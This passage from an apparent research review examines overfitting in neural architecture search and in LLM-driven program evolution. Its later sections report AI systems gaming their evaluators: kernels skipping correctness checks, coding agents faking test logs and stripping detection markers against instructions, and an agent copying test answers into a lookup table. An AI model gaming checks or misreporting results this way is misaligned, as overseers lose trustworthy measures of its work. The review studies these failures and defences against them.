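Researchers can measure how often such reversals happen by testing many architectures. Tuggener, Schmidhuber and Stadelmann (2021), in *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?*, drew 500 convolutional networks at random from a broad space called AnyNetX. Each network has four stages, and each stage has its own depth, width and two further settings. All 500 needed about the same amount of computation. They trained each one from scratch on ImageNet and on eight other datasets.

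The table gives Spearman's rank correlation between the networks' errors on ImageNet and on each of the other datasets. For the last column, the team replaced ImageNet with a random selection of its classes, about as many as the other dataset has.

| Dataset | Contents | Classes | Correlation with ImageNet | Correlation with matched subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insects | Museum specimens | 291 | 0.967 | 0.950 |
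| HAM10000 | Skin lesions | 7 | 0.517 | 0.608 |
| MLC2008 | Coral reefs | 9 | 0.476 | 0.811 |
| CIFAR-100 | Everyday objects | 100 | 0.476 | 0.595 |
| Concrete | Cracks in buildings | 2 | 0.001 | 0.106 |
| CIFAR-10 | Everyday objects | 10 | −0.104 | 0.450 |
| Natural | Landscapes and streets | 6 | −0.380 | 0.186 |
| Powerline | Power lines | 2 | −0.436 | 0.294 |
| Average | | | 0.190 | 0.507 |

The correlation between accuracies on two datasets determines how much of a network's lead on one carries over to the other. If accuracies are roughly normally distributed, the best of 500 networks on ImageNet should be about three standard deviations better than average on ImageNet, about 1.6 better than average on HAM10000, and about 1.4 worse than average on Powerline. Someone who needs to detect power lines would do better with a random network. Tuggener and colleagues draw this conclusion for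 Natural and CIFAR-10 too, although the correlation for CIFAR-10 is so close to zero that choosing by ImageNet would do little harm. Concrete is a special case because nearly every network solves it almost perfectly.

Depth and width account for much of the disagreement. The best networks on ImageNet had at least ten blocks in total, while the best on Powerline, Natural and CIFAR-100 had fewer. The number of classes partly explains this. As the team removed classes from ImageNet, deep networks lost their slight advantage and eventually did worse than shallow ones. Keeping all 1,000 classes but only ten pictures of each had a much smaller effect on the correlations, so dataset size is not the main cause.

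Short training may also have favoured the shallow networks. The team trained each network for 20 epochs on Powerline's 8,000 pictures, so it processed at most 160,000 pictures, compared with about 13 million on ImageNet. Deep networks had higher errors even on the training pictures, which rules out overfitting and is what unfinished training would produce. The team continued training the five best and five worst networks on Powerline and Natural for five times as long, and their order hardly changed. This is a weak check, because the best and worst networks are the least likely to change places. In a stronger check on CIFAR-10, the team trained all 500 networks for 200 epochs instead of 30, and the correlation with ImageNet fell slightly further.

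AmoebaNet transferred successfully from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet, even though architecture rankings on the two datasets are unrelated in AnyNetX. This is probably because the AmoebaNet search chose only the cell, while people set the depth and width by hand for each dataset. The cell seems to transfer better between collections of photographs than depth and width do.

The networks in NAS-Bench-201, a table of 15,625 cells, share a fixed layout and rank similarly on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a shrunken ImageNet. For *NAS-Bench-360*, Tu, Khodak and colleagues (2021) trained all 15,625 networks on NinaPro, which uses muscle signals from hand gestures, and on Darcy Flow, in which a network predicts the final state of a fluid from its initial conditions. Neither task's ranking correlated with the ranking on CIFAR-100.

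Noise explains some of this, because Tu and colleagues trained each network only once per task and NinaPro has just 3,956 examples. But they also measured how much each operation contributes to performance across the whole space. The contributions were similar on the three image datasets and very different on NinaPro and Darcy Flow. Because these contributions are averaged over many networks, luck affects them much less, so the tasks do seem to need different cells.

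Networks designed by experts can also transfer poorly. The Fourier neural operator, designed for problems such as Darcy Flow, has an error of 0.008 on that task, compared with 0.026 for the best search method in Tu and colleagues' main comparison. They also tested it on Cosmic, a task of finding traces of cosmic rays in telescope images. Its error there was 0.301, compared with 0.127 for the network experts had designed for the task. Poor transfer therefore does not prove that a search exploited its benchmark, because a specialised network may be what its designers wanted.

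### Better ImageNet networks on practical images

Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, asked whether networks that do better on ImageNet also do better on images collected for practical purposes. They took 19 networks with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83% and adapted each to six such datasets, tuning the training settings extensively. The networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, so the study doesn't test architecture alone.

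Across all 19 networks, higher ImageNet accuracy generally meant better results on the six other datasets. Among networks above 70% on ImageNet, the correlations were only 0.05 to 0.44. With so few networks, each correlation has a standard error of at least 0.25, so the slopes of the trend lines are more informative. Ten more points on ImageNet went with 2.9 more points on microscope images of proteins and 1.1 more on photographs from wildlife cameras. On the other four datasets, which covered eye disease, skin cancer, diseased cassava leaves and satellite images of land use, the gain was at most half a point.

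A flat trend could mean that the networks had reached the limit of what is possible. They probably had on the satellite images, where most exceeded 99%, but not on eye disease. Fang and colleagues improved their eye disease results with more training data, larger images and stronger data augmentation, and the winner of the original competition scored higher still. However, a deeper ResNet with a better ImageNet score did no better than a shallower one.

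The origin of the images seems to matter. An earlier study by Kornblith and others found consistent gains on 12 datasets, but Fang and colleagues found that all 12 came from the web. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 part of that study with their own procedure, they again found a strong correlation with ImageNet. Results on the practical datasets also predicted each other better than ImageNet results alone did, except for the nearly solved satellite images. An average over several practical datasets would therefore be a better guide to choosing a network for a new practical dataset.

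### Architectures whose neighbours also score well

*Neighborhood-Aware Neural Architecture Search* (2021) proposes a search method meant to find architectures that generalise better, without using a second dataset. The method scores each architecture by its performance combined with that of its neighbours, which differ from it by a small change such as one operation. An architecture that performs well only in one exact form therefore ranks below one that still performs well after small changes.

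Averaging an architecture's score with those of its neighbours is a reasonable way to reduce the effect of luck in training. If that luck has a standard deviation of one percentage point, the average over an architecture and nine neighbours has a standard deviation of about 0.3 points. Ageing evolution has a similar but weaker effect.

Selecting for good neighbours should do less to prevent specialisation to one dataset, because neighbours usually share the property that suits the dataset. In AnyNetX, a network that is too shallow for ImageNet is surrounded by others that are also too shallow. Similarly, if photographs need many convolutions and muscle signals do not, replacing one operation won't reveal the difference. Selecting for good neighbours can reject an accidental combination of choices, but detecting that a whole region of the search space is specialised requires testing on other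 datasets.

### Searching again on each new dataset

If a cell does not perform well on a new dataset, researchers can run the search again on that dataset, which tests the search method instead of one architecture. The comparison of eight methods on five image datasets suggested that new searches often find architectures little better than random ones, and results from more varied tasks are similar.

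Tu and colleagues ran regularized evolution and random search 500 times each in NAS-Bench-201, with the same time limit. On CIFAR-100, the average error was 27.77% for evolution and 28.45% for random search, a gap of about 12 standard errors. On Darcy Flow, the errors were 0.0244 for evolution and 0.0252 for random search, about two standard errors apart. On NinaPro, evolution's 8.15% and random search's 8.09% were not clearly different. Evolution therefore kept a clear advantage only on the kind of data that people had designed the search space for.

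Geada, Towers and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Use of Previously Unseen Neural Architecture Search Datasets*, created eight new datasets and kept them secret from the entrants in a competition. In one, Language, the network has to identify the language of four words encoded as a grid of black pixels. In another, Chesseract, it has to predict the result of a chess game from a position near the end. Geada and colleagues also ran existing methods on all eight datasets. Random search in the DARTS space averaged 80.4% accuracy, while PC-DARTS and DrNAS, two refinements of DARTS, averaged 80.3% and 78.8%. Random search beat both on three datasets, although on one of these it beat DrNAS by only one image in 10,000.

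The search space itself worked fairly well on other datasets. On CIFARTile, random search in the DARTS space reached 90.7%, while the best of seven standard networks reached 51.3%. This comparison favors the DARTS space, because CIFARTile consists of CIFAR-10 pictures and Geada and colleagues trained the standard networks with one set of untuned settings. On Language, one of the standard networks beat every search method.

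More recently, Jeong and colleagues had a language model write a new search space for each task. Their system had the best result on 11 of 17 tasks, but on only three of the seven from Geada and colleagues' collection. For Darcy Flow, all three language models the team tried proposed Fourier neural operators, which the DARTS space doesn't contain. Different training recipes explain part of the advantage over earlier methods. The networks still won on four of six tasks when the team retrained them with the recipe of einspace, the wide grammar-based space.

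Even a new search on the target dataset can overfit its validation data. Jeong and colleagues repeated six tasks with ten random seeds and compared the language model's first design with the one that evolution developed from it. Evolution lowered the test error significantly on three tasks. On the Language task, it lowered the median validation error from 7.47% to 6.92%, but the average test error rose from 1.64% to 2.10%. NinaPro showed the same pattern with smaller changes. Both rises in test error may be due to chance, but the lower validation error on these two tasks brought no visible improvement on the test data.

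### Search methods fitted to their benchmarks

Researchers choose search methods by their results on shared datasets, so a method can overfit those datasets, just as an architecture can. Lindauer and Hutter warned in 2019 that CIFAR-10 and the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text, still dominated evaluations after more than 300 papers on architecture search. They compared this to "testing on our training set of two samples".

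A made-up example shows why two datasets are too few. Suppose 300 search methods are equally good overall, but each one's advantage varies from dataset to dataset with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If researchers test every method on the same two datasets and pick the one with the best average, its advantage will look about one point larger than it is. With ten datasets, the exaggeration falls to about 0.45 points. Real methods resemble each other, which reduces the effect, but one point is more than most searches gain over random architectures.

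People can also fit a search method to a benchmark by adding rules to it. Xuanyi Dong and Yi Yang, who built NAS-Bench-201, give the example of limiting the number of residual connections. Such a limit can make a search look good on CIFAR-10 by steering it towards designs already known to work there. The rule that stops DARTS at two skip connections carries the same risk.

Results on other tasks suggest that what works on one dataset may not work on another. DARTS usually fills its NAS-Bench-201 cells with skip connections on image data, but Tu and colleagues found that it often chose convolutions on Darcy Flow. Limiting skip connections, which fixes DARTS on images, may therefore be unnecessary or harmful on other tasks. The ranking of search methods also changed. Hyperband, which starts many candidates and soon drops the weak ones, performed about as well as evolution on CIFAR-100, but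 its error on Darcy Flow was 22% lower than evolution's.

A common defence is that a search method's settings must be tuned before it will work on new data. Lindauer and Hutter reply that this only replaces manual design of networks with manual tuning of search methods. They want researchers to count the tuning time as part of the search.

People can't tune a method to a secret dataset until it is published. Geada and colleagues acknowledge that their eight datasets could become standard benchmarks, and call for a continuing supply of new ones. Jeong and colleagues tried to preserve the secrecy by hiding the tasks' names and subjects from their language model. The model could still inspect the data, but they observed that it recognised only the chess task.

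The competition gives limited evidence that methods built for unknown data generalise better. Its entrants had 24 hours of computing for three datasets, and Geada and colleagues credit them with the best results on three of the eight datasets. On one of these, where the task was to name the country in a satellite image, the margin was 0.05 points. On Chesseract, the best entry reached 62.98%, but random search in another search space, Bonsai, had reached 68.83%.

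## What happens when the evolved object is a program

Cells in the AmoebaNet search were only graphs of standard image operations, so they had almost no way to trigger a fault in their evaluator. Many newer searches evolve program code instead, and a language model writes the mutations. In each cycle, the software picks a program that scored well, asks the model to improve it, then runs and scores the new version. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve works like this, and so does OpenEvolve, an open-source version of it.

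The evolved program may define a single layer of a network, or a whole network with its loss and training loop. In the least restricted systems, it also contains the code that measures its own accuracy, which gives it the kind of access that allowed a GenProg program to delete the correct answers.

### Routes to a false score

A candidate program again has direct access to the evaluator whenever its code runs alongside the scoring code without a barrier between them. Even with a barrier, the program's output may be a long array, a mathematical construction or a log of completed tests. These can be more complicated than the ten class scores of an image network, so the evaluator can mishandle them in more ways.

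Exploits are also easier to reach when a language model writes the mutations. A random change to a program usually breaks it, so random mutation would almost never produce an exploit that needs ten correct lines of code. A language model can write all ten in one edit. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) measured how often frontier coding models try to pass software tests without solving the task. Nearly every model tried, even though the team had hardened the test environment. The study used ordinary programming tasks, not evolutionary searches, but the same kind of model writes the mutations in those searches.

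A program can also store far more information than a cell. AmoebaNet's cells were too small to hold the labels of its validation images, but those labels take up only about two kilobytes and would easily fit in a program. The small size of the search's output therefore no longer limits overfitting, and it matters much more whether the program or the model that writes it has access to the labels.

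### Exploits that developers have reported

The best-known case is Sakana AI's AI CUDA Engineer, a system that evolves CUDA kernels, small programs that run on a GPU, to run faster while still giving the right output. In February 2025 the company announced speed-ups of 10 to 100 times, but outsiders could not reproduce them. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that the company then said the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

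Sakana's follow-up paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), includes kernels that passed the checks of KernelBench, a public benchmark, with fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. The team responded with a new benchmark that tests kernels under more varied conditions. The old results still cause extra work for others. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compared its own kernels with Sakana's archive of about 30,000. For each of 59 problems, its team took the fastest archived kernel marked as correct, reviewed it for gaming, and moved on to the next fastest if that one failed.

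The Darwin Gödel Machine, also from Sakana AI, evolves coding agents that rewrite their own code. *The Darwin Gödel Machine* reports that some agents wrote fake logs showing that they had run their tests and passed. The logs became part of the agent's context, so it later treated untested changes as tested. The developers then created a score for this behaviour and asked the system to improve it. The score relied on special markers in the agent's output to detect the fake logs. Many of the resulting changes reduced the problem, but one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, which its instructions forbade.

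The main result could still be true despite these exploits. The agents went from solving 20% of the software problems in the benchmark SWE-bench to solving 50%. In another experiment, agents selected only on Python tasks also improved on tasks in Rust, C++ and Go. A trick that depended on the Python tests would probably not have carried over to other languages.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve took advantage of approximate checks on problems in pure mathematics. For example, if a problem requires a function that is positive everywhere but the checker tests it at only a thousand points, a function that dips below zero only between those points will pass. The system also exploited unreliable answers when the evaluation relied on a cheap language model.

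In other cases the evaluator did not enforce a requirement that its designers took for granted. Language models store intermediate results for earlier text and have to discard some when memory runs out. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) evolved rules for discarding them and reports that two of these rules discarded nothing. The evaluator had never checked how many results they kept. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) describes a similar case in a search for ways to balance the work of a language model's components, called experts, across machines. One program achieved an excellent balance by giving 97% of the experts zero weight.

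Such reports, like the older anecdotes, don't show how common exploits are. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* provides a rate. It let agents optimise code against a public set of evaluations, then scored the results on held-out tasks. In 73.8% of the KernelBench optimisations and 46.8% of those on ALE-Bench, a set of algorithm problems, the public score improved but the held-out score did not. The share rose from 26.4% after 10 optimisation steps to 57.8% after 100.

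The paper calls all of these cases reward hacking, but its criterion also covers luck and overfitting, so the figures don't measure the rate of deliberate cheating or evaluator faults. The cases do fit this report's definition of an exploit if the held-out tasks are an equally valid test.

### A search for new attention layers

In *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied program evolution to neural architecture. Their system, ASI-Arch, searched for better linear attention layers. Ordinary attention compares every token in a text with every other, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length, while linear attention needs computation proportional to the length. The baseline was DeltaNet, a layer designed by people.

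One cycle of the search works as follows:

1. Draw a parent from the ten best architectures so far, and four further examples from places 11 to 50.
2. Give a language model summaries of these architectures and relevant notes from about 100 research papers. The model explains an idea for a new layer and writes the code.
3. Compare the idea with the five most similar earlier ones and reject it if it adds nothing new. Check the code for excessive computation and other faults, using both automatic analysis and a language model.
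4. Train a small network of 20 million parameters with the new layer. If the code crashes, another model repairs it. Stop the run if the loss is suspiciously low or training takes more than twice as long as the baseline's.
5. Test the network on 500 questions from each benchmark and calculate its fitness.
6. Have a language model analyse the result and store its conclusions for later cycles.

The fitness is

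F = ⅓ · [σ(Δloss) + σ(Δbenchmark) + J]

where the two Δ terms are the improvements over DeltaNet in loss and in benchmark score, and J is a rating between 0 and 1 from a language model. This judge considers the design's complexity, efficiency, elegance and novelty. The function σ is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that flattens towards 1. In its standard form, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), it rises from 0.50 at x = 0 to 0.73, 0.88, 0.95 and 0.98 as x goes from 1 to 4, so each further step adds less.

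The sigmoid limits how much an exploit can raise a candidate's fitness. With the standard form, a candidate equal to DeltaNet gets 0.5 on each of the first two terms, so a false gain on the benchmarks adds at most one sixth to its fitness. However, parents are chosen from the ten highest-ranked candidates, and if the leading scores are close together, one sixth is more than enough to put a candidate among them.

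The flattening also gives the judge more influence as the search goes on. After about 900 experiments, total fitness grew more slowly, although loss and benchmark scores were still improving and the judge's ratings kept rising. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that the designs became more principled and refined. But the ratings would also rise if the search adapted to the judge's preferences, and the ratings alone are not enough to tell which happened.

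### Checks for leaked text

These networks learn by predicting the next token, so a layer that lets information from later tokens reach earlier positions makes the task trivial. A language model can easily write such a layer by mistake, and the search would then select it for its very low loss.

ASI-Arch discards any candidate whose loss is more than 10% below DeltaNet's, assuming it probably has a leak. This threshold would also reject a real breakthrough and could miss a small leak. The code check in step 3 also looks for leaks, but the strictest test runs only after the search. It changes the later tokens of a text and checks that the network's internal values for earlier tokens stay the same. A layer with a small leak could therefore have influenced the search as a parent, but it should not have become a finalist.

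The search ran 1,773 experiments. In 1,350 of them, the new architecture beat DeltaNet and passed the other filters. Xu and colleagues enlarged about 150 of these to 340 million parameters, and 105 achieved record results in their comparison. They then trained the best five at 1.3 billion parameters on 15 billion tokens.

### Results on tasks outside the selection

The final evaluation also tested the winners on six benchmarks that had played no part in the search. The table gives the difference between each model's average accuracy and DeltaNet's, in percentage points, calculated from the averages that Xu and colleagues report. Mamba2 and Gated DeltaNet are human designs.

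| Network | Eight tasks used in the search | Six new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the five finalists | +0.77 | +0.29 |
| FusionGatedFIRNet, the best finalist overall | +1.52 | +0.25 |
| HierGateNet, the best finalist on new tasks | +0.83 | +0.66 |
| Mamba2 | +0.71 | −0.13 |
| Gated DeltaNet | −0.67 | −0.46 |

The results give little sign that the search overfitted its benchmarks. The finalists' average gain over DeltaNet fell by more than half on the new tasks, which partial overfitting could explain. But Mamba2's lead over DeltaNet disappeared entirely, although this search had not selected Mamba2, so the new tasks may suit DeltaNet. The finalists' lead over Mamba2 grew from 0.06 points on the old tasks to 0.42 on the new ones.

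The finalists' gains are also small, which makes them weak evidence of a real improvement. Scores on QA4MRE, one of the new tasks, move in steps of 0.83 points, which suggests the test has 120 questions. Two more correct answers there would raise the six-task average by 0.28 points, almost the finalists' entire gain.

Xu and colleagues emphasise that their best architecture improved on DeltaNet by 0.97 points, nearly three times Mamba2's gain of 0.34. The 0.97 figure combines old and new tasks and comes from the best of five finalists, so selection inflates it somewhat. The five finalists improved by 0.56 points on average.

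The comparison also has no equivalent of the random baseline, which would be architectures the same language model wrote without any selection. Xu and colleagues did compare ASI-Arch with OpenEvolve, giving each the same language model and 120 attempts. ASI-Arch reached a mean benchmark accuracy of 35.0%, against 34.05% for OpenEvolve and 32.05% for DeltaNet. However, 37.4% of ASI-Arch's attempts produced a valid architecture, against only 8.3% of OpenEvolve's. This comparison is therefore between the best of about 45 candidates and the best of about 10, and the best of a larger group tends to score higher by chance alone.

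Some of the design rules seem to work in other types of network. ASI-Arch summarised the common features of its 105 record-setting designs and applied them to three other families. At 340 million parameters, accuracy rose by 0.35 points for Mamba2, 0.14 for HGRN2 and 2.05 for GLA, which is closely related to DeltaNet. These results are again for selected variants.

A larger change in the type of network considerably changes how the designs rank. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model-Guided Evolutionary Discovery of Native Neural Architectures*, rebuilt 97 ASI-Arch designs as spiking networks, in which neurons communicate through on-or-off pulses. Kendall's tau between the original and spiking rankings on the same text was 0.30, so about 35% of pairs changed order. Their own search therefore trains candidates as spiking networks from the start. A language model rewrites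 the code of one block, and the surrounding network stays fixed.

### Shortcuts in a search for recommendation models

A more direct experiment placed shortcuts in the evaluation on purpose. Gao, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *DualEvolve*, evolve recommendation mechanisms, programs that predict which product or film a person will choose next. A candidate defines both the model and its training. The fitness is

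0.6 · HR@5 + 0.4 · NDCG@5

HR@5 is the share of people for whom the item they chose is among the program's top five out of 100 options. NDCG@5 gives more credit the higher that item ranks. Neither can exceed 1, so the highest possible fitness is 1.

The team added four shortcuts to the validation software. A program could use them to shrink the set of options, replace the wrong options with easier ones, inflate the reported score or read the correct answers. The team then varied what it told the language model and ran two searches under each condition, with 28 mechanisms per search.

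| What the language model was told | Mechanisms that used a shortcut | Searches that used a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the shortcuts | 0 of 56 | 0 of 2 |
| Two of the shortcuts | 0 of 56 | 0 of 2 |
| All four, with permission to use them | 25 of 56 | 1 of 2 |

All 25 cases came from the same search. Its winner depended on the shortcuts, so it could not run in the ordinary evaluator. It had a validation score of 1.6961, while the test results of DualEvolve's normal search on the same data and type of model correspond to a fitness of about 0.26. The other search under full disclosure used no shortcuts.

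Six searches are too few to establish that disclosure caused the exploit. If one of them would have used shortcuts under any condition, there was a one-in-three chance that it would be run under full disclosure. The 112 mechanisms without shortcuts under the other two conditions are not independent tests, because mechanisms within a search descend from one another. Even if each search had a 50% chance of using shortcuts, all four searches under those conditions would avoid them about 6% of the time.

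Full disclosure differed from partial disclosure in both naming all four shortcuts and permitting their use, so the experiment can't show whether the information or the permission made the difference. It does show how quickly an exploit can take over a search. Once a candidate with an impossible score becomes the parent, its descendants inherit the shortcut, and no program without a shortcut can match that score.

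A shortcut that raised the fitness from 0.26 to 0.30 would be harder to detect than an impossible score, because it would look like progress. Bertran and colleagues' agents likewise began training on validation data when they had access to it and were told to maximise the score.

### Restricting what the program can change

DualEvolve normally keeps data loading, evaluation and the rule for accepting new programs outside the code that the language model can edit. Before running a candidate, it also scans the code for system commands and for ways of reading files that might contain the answers.

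These barriers protect the evaluator but do not remove luck. A new mechanism replaces the current best if its validation score is higher by more than

δ · [1 + 0.5 · max(0, ρ − 1)]

where δ is a noise threshold and ρ is the new mechanism's training cost divided by the old one's. In most settings, Gao and colleagues set δ to 0.25 · √2 · s, where s is the standard deviation between repeated training runs. The difference between two runs of equally good mechanisms has a standard deviation of √2 · s, so the threshold is only a quarter of that. If the noise is normally distributed, a mechanism that is equally good and costs the same to train passes about 40% of the time.

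The test results suggest that the search still made real progress. The search did not use test data for selection, and DualEvolve's mechanisms had higher average test scores than those of two other program searches, OpenEvolve and DeepEvolve, in all 64 comparisons. These comparisons apply four related measures to each of 16 combinations of dataset and starting model, so they are much weaker evidence than 64 independent successes would be.

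Short training misranked some candidates here too. In only seven of the 16 searches had the mechanism with the best score after full training also ranked first after short training. To see what short training had missed, the team fully trained 67 rejected candidates from three of the searches. One beat the winner of its search, and two tied with the winners of theirs.

Another defence is to restrict edits to marked parts of a program. *Let the Barbarians In* reports that exploits were more frequent and more subtle when the language model could rewrite a whole file than when it could submit only limited edits. But software has to enforce the limits. In the search for memory-saving rules, OpenEvolve marked some code as locked, but its standard prompt did not mention the marks and it did not check whether edits respected them. A later program changed locked code and got a false high score. The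 search had meanwhile dropped the best valid program, which the researchers recovered and reported instead.

Mathematical searches can often cleanly separate the evolved code from the code that scores it. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) describes an AlphaEvolve example in which the evolved function only proposes the centres of circles, and a fixed program calculates the radius that serves as the score. The function can choose the centres by any method, because the score depends only on where they are. People still have to make sure that this score reflects the mathematical problem.

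Some systems use a second language model to check candidates for exploits. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) presents Vesper, in which a separate agent reads the code of each successful candidate and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluation. Suspected exploits cannot become parents, which keeps them from spreading, but this depends on how well the second agent identifies them. Asking an agent to criticise its own work is less reliable. In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, self-criticism reduced the share of false gains on KernelBench by 17 to 19 percentage points in some cases, had no consistent effect on ALE-Bench and made the problem worse in some settings.

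### Noise in self-reported scores

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest measurement of what a separate evaluator achieves. The system it describes evolves complete machine learning programs for 30 past Kaggle competitions. An earlier study by some of the same researchers had found that choosing the final program by test score instead of validation score would raise the share of runs that win a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. Researchers therefore suspected that long searches overfit their validation data.

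In that earlier setup, each program measured its own accuracy. Programs could divide the data in different ways, so some got easier validation sets than others. They could also contain mistakes in the scoring code. AIRA2 instead divides the labelled data once, before the search starts:

- 80% is for training, and the agents can see its labels.
- 10% provides the fitness score. The agents see the score but not the labels.
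- 10% is for choosing the final program. Neither the agents nor the search uses it before then.

A separate program does all the scoring. The competition's own test set remains outside this division and measures the final result.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues compared this arrangement with the old one, in which agents scored themselves. The main measure was the percentile rank that a program would have reached among the competition's human entrants. By their estimate, the new evaluation improved it by 13.0 points after 24 hours and 18.4 points after 72. The averages in their main table differ by slightly more:

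| Version | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Agents score themselves | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| No evolution | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |

With self-scoring, two more days of search brought no improvement. With the fixed evaluation, the programs kept getting better.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested whether the search overfitted the 10% that guided it by comparing two ways of choosing the final program. One used the same 10%, and the other used the 10% that the search had never touched. Test results from the first method improved steadily, whereas overfitting should have made them worsen as the search went on. The two methods also performed almost equally well. The researchers conclude that the decline in earlier work came from noisy and inconsistent evaluation, not from memorising the validation data.

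The evidence supports this conclusion for searches of this length, but "noise" here includes several different problems. The new arrangement used a fixed data split, hid the labels and moved the scoring out of the agents' control, all at once. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much each change contributed, and the gain could reflect less luck, fewer bugs or less gaming. The researchers expect that true overfitting may become a problem when agents have more computing power.

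One of the bugs came from a competition to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, with a tie as the third possible outcome. The score was log loss, which is 0 for perfect predictions and about 1.1 for giving all three outcomes equal probability. An agent's program stored the correct outcomes as words but gave the scoring function the numbers 0, 1 and 2 as the possible outcomes. The function found no matches and returned 0 for any predictions, so the search treated an unremarkable program as perfect.

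Neither retesting nor ageing would have exposed this error, because every copy of the program gets the same perfect score. A separate evaluator removes the problem because the program no longer calculates its own score.

### What evolution adds to the language model

The version of AIRA2 without evolution is the closest equivalent of random search for programs. Its agents write each program without seeing earlier ones, and the system keeps the best. Evolution's lead over this version grew from 5.2 percentile points after 3 hours to 10.8 after 72. Each average has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the final gap is a little over twice its own standard error. This is good evidence that evolution improved the programs rather than only raising their fitness, because the evaluator was separate and the result comes from test data.

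Evolution is not always the best way to guide a language model, though. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam et al., 2026) compared six research agents on 18 machine learning tasks, using the same language model, code editor and hidden test data. A simple agent that keeps a change only if it improves the validation score had an average normalised improvement of 0.192, compared with 0.193 for the best agent, which uses a complex tree search. OpenEvolve, an evolutionary agent, ranked in the middle. It produced the most varied programs but stayed closest to the starting code.

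### Answers available outside the evaluator

Hiding the labels does not help if an agent can get them elsewhere. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also ran AIRA2 on AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 tasks from recent research, and it beat the best published result on 11. They then inspected the code by hand and found that six of the 11 results came from sound methods, while the other five raised concerns.

The most serious case was FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports. The agent downloaded the original dataset and built a lookup table of the test answers. It scored a perfect 1.0, against a published record of 0.78. On a language task called WSC, all three runs trained on public examples that AIRS-Bench uses as its test set. The remaining three results relied on existing language models that had probably seen the test problems or had already learned a very similar task. But a user who only wants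 a working classifier would have no reason to avoid a well-prepared model.

Most of the sound results came from tasks where the agent trained its models from scratch. On four tasks predicting properties of molecules, it reduced the error to 8% to 29% below the published records. It did so by combining known types of network and adding features from physics, much as experienced Kaggle competitors would.
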